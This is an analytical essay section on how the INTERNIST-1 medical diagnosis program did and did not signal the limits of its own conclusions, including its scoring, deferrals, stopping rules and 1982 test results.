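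A better test would have been to run QMR and QMR-DT on the nineteen cases from 1969, which could have shown whether they avoided the six wrong attributions. But by then the developers knew the cases too well for the results to be a fair measure of overall accuracy.

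## What the program could tell about its own gaps

INTERNIST-1's errors would have been less dangerous if the program had warned physicians when an answer was unreliable. A program can warn that it cannot choose between the diseases on its list, that some of the patient's findings remain unexplained, or that the list itself may be wrong. The list may be wrong because the right disease is missing or because the program has misclassified the patient's problem. For a patient with jaundice and a cough, the program might report that it cannot choose between hepatitis and a bile-duct stone, that neither explains the cough, or that the main illness may not be a liver disease.

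### Uncertainty between diseases

INTERNIST-1 could express uncertainty by deferring a problem instead of concluding a disease. If that distinction was informative, its conclusions should have been right more often than the diseases at the top of its deferred lists. The counts from the 1982 test allow a check, both for the program and for the physicians:

| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital clinicians | Case discussants |
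|---|---|---|---|
| Definitive diagnoses that were right | 17 of 22 (77%) | 23 of 31 (74%) | 29 of 40 (73%) |
| Tentative diagnoses that were right | 8 of 14 (57%) | 5 of 10 (50%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Share of all diagnoses that were definitive | 61% | 76% | 83% |

The program's definitive diagnoses were right 20 percentage points more often than its tentative ones. The gap was 24 points for the hospital clinicians and essentially zero for the discussants. The program's stated certainty was therefore about as informative as the hospital clinicians', and it gave tentative answers more often than they did.

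These numbers are very small, though. If the program's definitive answers and deferrals were equally reliable, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in favor of the definitive answers about 18% of the time. The scoring also understated the value of a deferral, because it gave no credit when the right disease was second on the list, where a physician would still have seen it.

The percentages also leave out the diseases for which the program gave no answer. Counting both missed diseases and wrong diagnoses, INTERNIST-1 made 29 errors and the hospital clinicians made 28. But 18 of the program's errors were misses and only 11 were wrong diagnoses. If each wrong diagnosis took the place of at most one missed disease, the program gave no answer for at least seven of the diseases it missed. The same calculation gives a minimum of two for the clinicians and zero for the discussants.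 A physician can treat a tentative diagnosis with caution, but has no warning about a disease that the program never mentions.

A definitive diagnosis also did not always rest on the same kind of evidence. The program could conclude a disease because it led by 90 points, because it had no competitors, or because the program had run out of useful questions. In the transcript of Case 30-1969, the word "CONCLUDE" introduces both chronic active hepatitis and hepatic encephalopathy, although the program had relaxed its standard for encephalopathy. A physician could not tell from the printed conclusion which kind of evidence it rested on.

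### Findings left unexplained

The program kept a list of the findings that each disease could not explain, which Sherman calls the disease's "shelf". The transcript that Miller and colleagues printed lists the unexplained findings after the word "DISREGARDING", so a physician could read them.

In Case 30-1969, the list of unexplained findings had 15 entries when hepatitis was the leading disease, and 12 when the program moved on to the fluid in the abdomen. Encephalopathy then explained two of these, the tremor and the ammonia level. The other ten were still unexplained when the run stopped, including the sharp chest pain, an enlarged thyroid gland, a stool test positive for blood and a raised blood sugar. A physician would want to know about these even after three correct diagnoses.

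However, the printed list was incomplete. Eleven of the 50 findings the user had entered as present, including rapid breathing and the old peptic ulcer, appear neither on the first "DISREGARDING" list nor among the findings that hepatitis explained. Miller and colleagues do not say why.

The program could also remove a finding from consideration without having a good explanation for it. Attributing findings to the wrong cause led to six of the errors in the 1982 test. Deferring a problem had a similar effect. Pople writes that the program set aside the findings behind a deferred problem "as though a positive decision had been made" in favor of some unidentified disease on the list. The program then stopped looking for other causes of those findings, at least for the time being.

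An unexplained finding could lead the program to add another disease, but never to withdraw one it had already concluded. If none of the competing diseases explained the finding, each lost the same number of points, so the finding did not affect the choice between them. Even with an import of 5, it would not have made the program slower to conclude the leading disease.

This is right if the patient has one of the competing diseases and another disease that causes the finding. But if the patient has none of the competing diseases, the finding may be the best evidence that the whole list is wrong, and the scoring cancels it out.

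### A problem the program could not question

Pople thought the main difficulty with the program's decision method was that it could not check whether it had chosen the right problem to work on. He traced this to the temporary groups of competing diseases that INTERNIST-1 formed for each patient. The program had no stored description of these groups, so it could compare the diseases within a group but had no criteria for deciding whether the patient belonged in that group.

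Pople's example is a patient with jaundice, itching, pale stools and a high blood level of the enzyme alkaline phosphatase, a fairly typical picture of cholestasis, or impaired bile flow. The program's hierarchy of diseases had a cholestasis category, but it contained only the diseases that mainly appear in this form. Other diseases that can cause cholestasis were elsewhere in the hierarchy. Alcoholic hepatitis was under inflammation of the liver cells, primary biliary cirrhosis under scarring of the liver, and infectious mononucleosis under infections of the lymph nodes.

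Any of these diseases might have been the cause, so the program could not safely narrow the diagnosis to the cholestasis category. When the evidence supported nothing more precise, a physician could say that the patient had impaired bile flow of unknown cause, but INTERNIST-1 had no reliable way to give that answer.

The program's questions did little to test its choice of problem. Pople describes two reasons for collecting more information about a patient: to distinguish between the diseases in a group, and to check the assumptions that led to the group. INTERNIST-1 chose its questions to evaluate the diseases already in the group. The answers often exposed a bad choice anyway, but only when they happened to favor a disease outside the group.

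Pople wrote that starting on the wrong problem "rarely leads to a false conclusion". Later in the same chapter, he conceded that the program sometimes failed to find the right problem and got incorrect results. In the 1982 test, 5 of the program's 22 definitive diagnoses (23%) were wrong.

That figure seems too high for "rarely", but it does not refute Pople. He meant false conclusions that followed from a bad start, and Miller and colleagues do not report how the five runs began. One of the five was presumably the liver cancer in Case 23-1969, an anatomical error. Pople also based his claim on several years of experience with the program, while the test covered nineteen hard cases.

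His remark is less reassuring than it sounds because it concerns only false conclusions. A bad choice of problem could also make the program miss a disease, and the test recorded 18 misses. Whatever caused the five false conclusions, an error rate of nearly one in four is too high for a physician to accept the program's conclusions unchecked.

### Conclusions reached for lack of questions

If INTERNIST-1 ran out of useful questions while pursuing a single disease, it reached what Pople called a "peremptory conclusion", without the usual 90-point lead. It could therefore give a definitive diagnosis before the investigation was complete.

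Suppose a disease leads its only competitor by 50 points, and one useful question remains. The question concerns a finding that has an evoking strength of 4 and a frequency of 2 for the leading disease and is not in the competitor's profile.

| Answer | Leader's advantage | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Rises above 90 | Concludes the disease |
| Not available | Stays at 50 | Concludes the disease under the relaxed rule |
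| Absent | Falls to 46 | Concludes the disease under the relaxed rule |

The program reaches the same diagnosis whatever the answer is. If the finding had a frequency of 3, its absence would subtract 7 points and reduce the advantage to 43. The program would then have to discriminate between the two diseases, and would defer if it had no useful questions left. A difference of a few points could determine whether a negative answer led to a deferral.

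There is a reasonable argument for relaxing the rule. Physicians often have to act without a definitive test, and Pople thought it a great strength that the program could solve difficult cases without evidence available only from a biopsy or an autopsy. In Case 30-1969, the diagnosis of encephalopathy was correct, and it would have been hard to justify a lumbar puncture just to give the program its full 90 points.

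The program should have marked a diagnosis reached under relaxed criteria as less certain. Instead, it treated the diagnosis like any other and removed the findings that the disease explained, so a weakly supported diagnosis could affect the rest of the session as much as a strongly supported one.

Szolovits and Pauker wrote that in purely diagnostic programs such as INTERNIST-1 and the Present Illness Program, the criteria for stopping were "either arbitrary or altogether absent". INTERNIST-1 required the same 90-point lead whether a mistake would be trivial or fatal, while some other programs weighed the harm of missing a disease against the harm of diagnosing it wrongly.

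INTERNIST-1 had explicit rules, so "arbitrary" is a closer description than "altogether absent." The team had based the 90-point lead on the program's scoring scale, not on what a wrong diagnosis would do to the patient.

### How Case 30-1969 ended

Miller and colleagues stopped the printed run of Case 30-1969 because the program had covered all the relevant major diagnoses.

The team could make this decision because it knew the diagnoses from the published case. INTERNIST-1 did not have them, and its own rule would have kept it working on the arthritis, the pleurisy and any other important findings. A physician with a new patient would not have known the diagnoses either, and would have had to let the program continue or guess from the leftover findings whether another serious disease was present.

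The program had no step for judging that it had found the main illnesses and could leave the rest for later. That judgment requires some idea of which diseases matter most to the patient, but the program's stopping rule depended only on the import of each finding.

Pople was more worried about the opposite error, that the program would stop too early because it had wrongly counted a finding as explained. The same rule could cause both errors because it checked whether the profiles of the concluded diseases contained the important findings, which is only a rough guide to whether the diagnosis is complete.

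### Deferral and the limits of physicians

The program deferred in 14 of its 36 scored answers. Deferral indicated uncertainty and was safer than a false conclusion, but the uncertainty was only about which disease on the list was present. If the patient had none of those diseases, the deferral would still direct the physician to the wrong list.

It might seem unfair to expect more of the program, since physicians also tend to keep their first view of a case. In four of the five cases where the program reached a false conclusion, the discussant was wrong too, so some of these cases may have been misleading.

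Pople, however, saw this human weakness as a reason to build diagnostic programs. A physician with the wrong view of a case, he wrote, will probably not ask the questions that would correct it. Consulting another specialist helps because the specialist may see the problem differently. A program meant to act as a consultant should also be able to offer a different view. If it cannot check its own interpretation of the case, it may be least useful in the cases where a second opinion is most needed.

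According to Pople, physicians often respond to a result that does not fit by confirming it with another test or going back to the original source. INTERNIST-1 did not ask the user to recheck an entry, because it chose its questions from findings it had no information about. A low import could reduce the effect of a doubtful finding, but it could not reflect a reason to distrust one patient's result.

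### What a better check would require

Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, credited INTERNIST-1 with handling coexisting diseases better than the Present Illness Program. But they thought that programs that match patients to stored disease profiles were "virtually unable to cope with variations in the clinical picture". They also objected that such programs could not explain their conclusions. They described explanation as a possible check, arguing that any consultant must justify a diagnosis to the physician responsible for the patient.

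They favored programs that predicted a disease's effects on the patient and compared them with the data. For example, if a patient has lost some blood, but not enough to explain a severe anemia, the program should look for another source of bleeding and, if it finds none, consider a laboratory error.

Such a check could reveal a bad explanation even when every alternative on the list was worse. INTERNIST-1 mostly could not perform it because a disease profile gave the frequency of a finding, but usually not how large an abnormality the disease could produce in a particular patient. CADUCEUS was meant to reason about causes in more detail, but in 1984 it was estimated to be another five to ten years from general release.

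A program that detected a mismatch would still have had to decide how to respond. Szolovits and Pauker discussed this problem in ABEL, the program for disorders of the body's salts and acidity, where an unexpected result could mean either that the current explanation was right but needed more detail or that the program should replace it. They also asked how a program could recognize that an apparently simple case was complex without treating every case that way. A program that flagged a problem at every stray finding would be of little use, because most patients have at least one such finding.

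### Using the knowledge base as a textbook

The knowledge base could also be useful without a program that judged its own conclusions. In *An Appraisal of INTERNIST-I*, Wolfram (1994) considered the knowledge base the project's major result. Wolfram expected QMR to have the most success in the near future of the systems that grew out of the project, as an "electronic textbook" for physicians.

Schwartz and colleagues had seen similar advantages. The knowledge base gave numerical estimates of how common and how informative each finding was, while textbooks often used vague words such as "frequently". It could also generate a checklist of diseases to consider. They warned that these lists were usually too long to narrow the diagnosis much, but thought they could help a physician avoid overlooking a disease.

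Some gaps are easier to see in a textbook than in the program's output. A physician who looks up a disease and finds no entry knows that it is missing, but a ranked list of diagnoses does not show whether the knowledge base lacks the right one. A user who could not find a term for a symptom would notice the gap in the vocabulary, but INTERNIST-1 would analyze the case as if the symptom did not exist.

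A physician can look up a disease in the knowledge base only after thinking of it. Miller later argued that computer-assisted diagnosis should supplement a clinician's skill and never replace it. On that view, the physician must still notice that something is wrong when a patient has a disease that the physician hasn't considered and the knowledge base doesn't contain.
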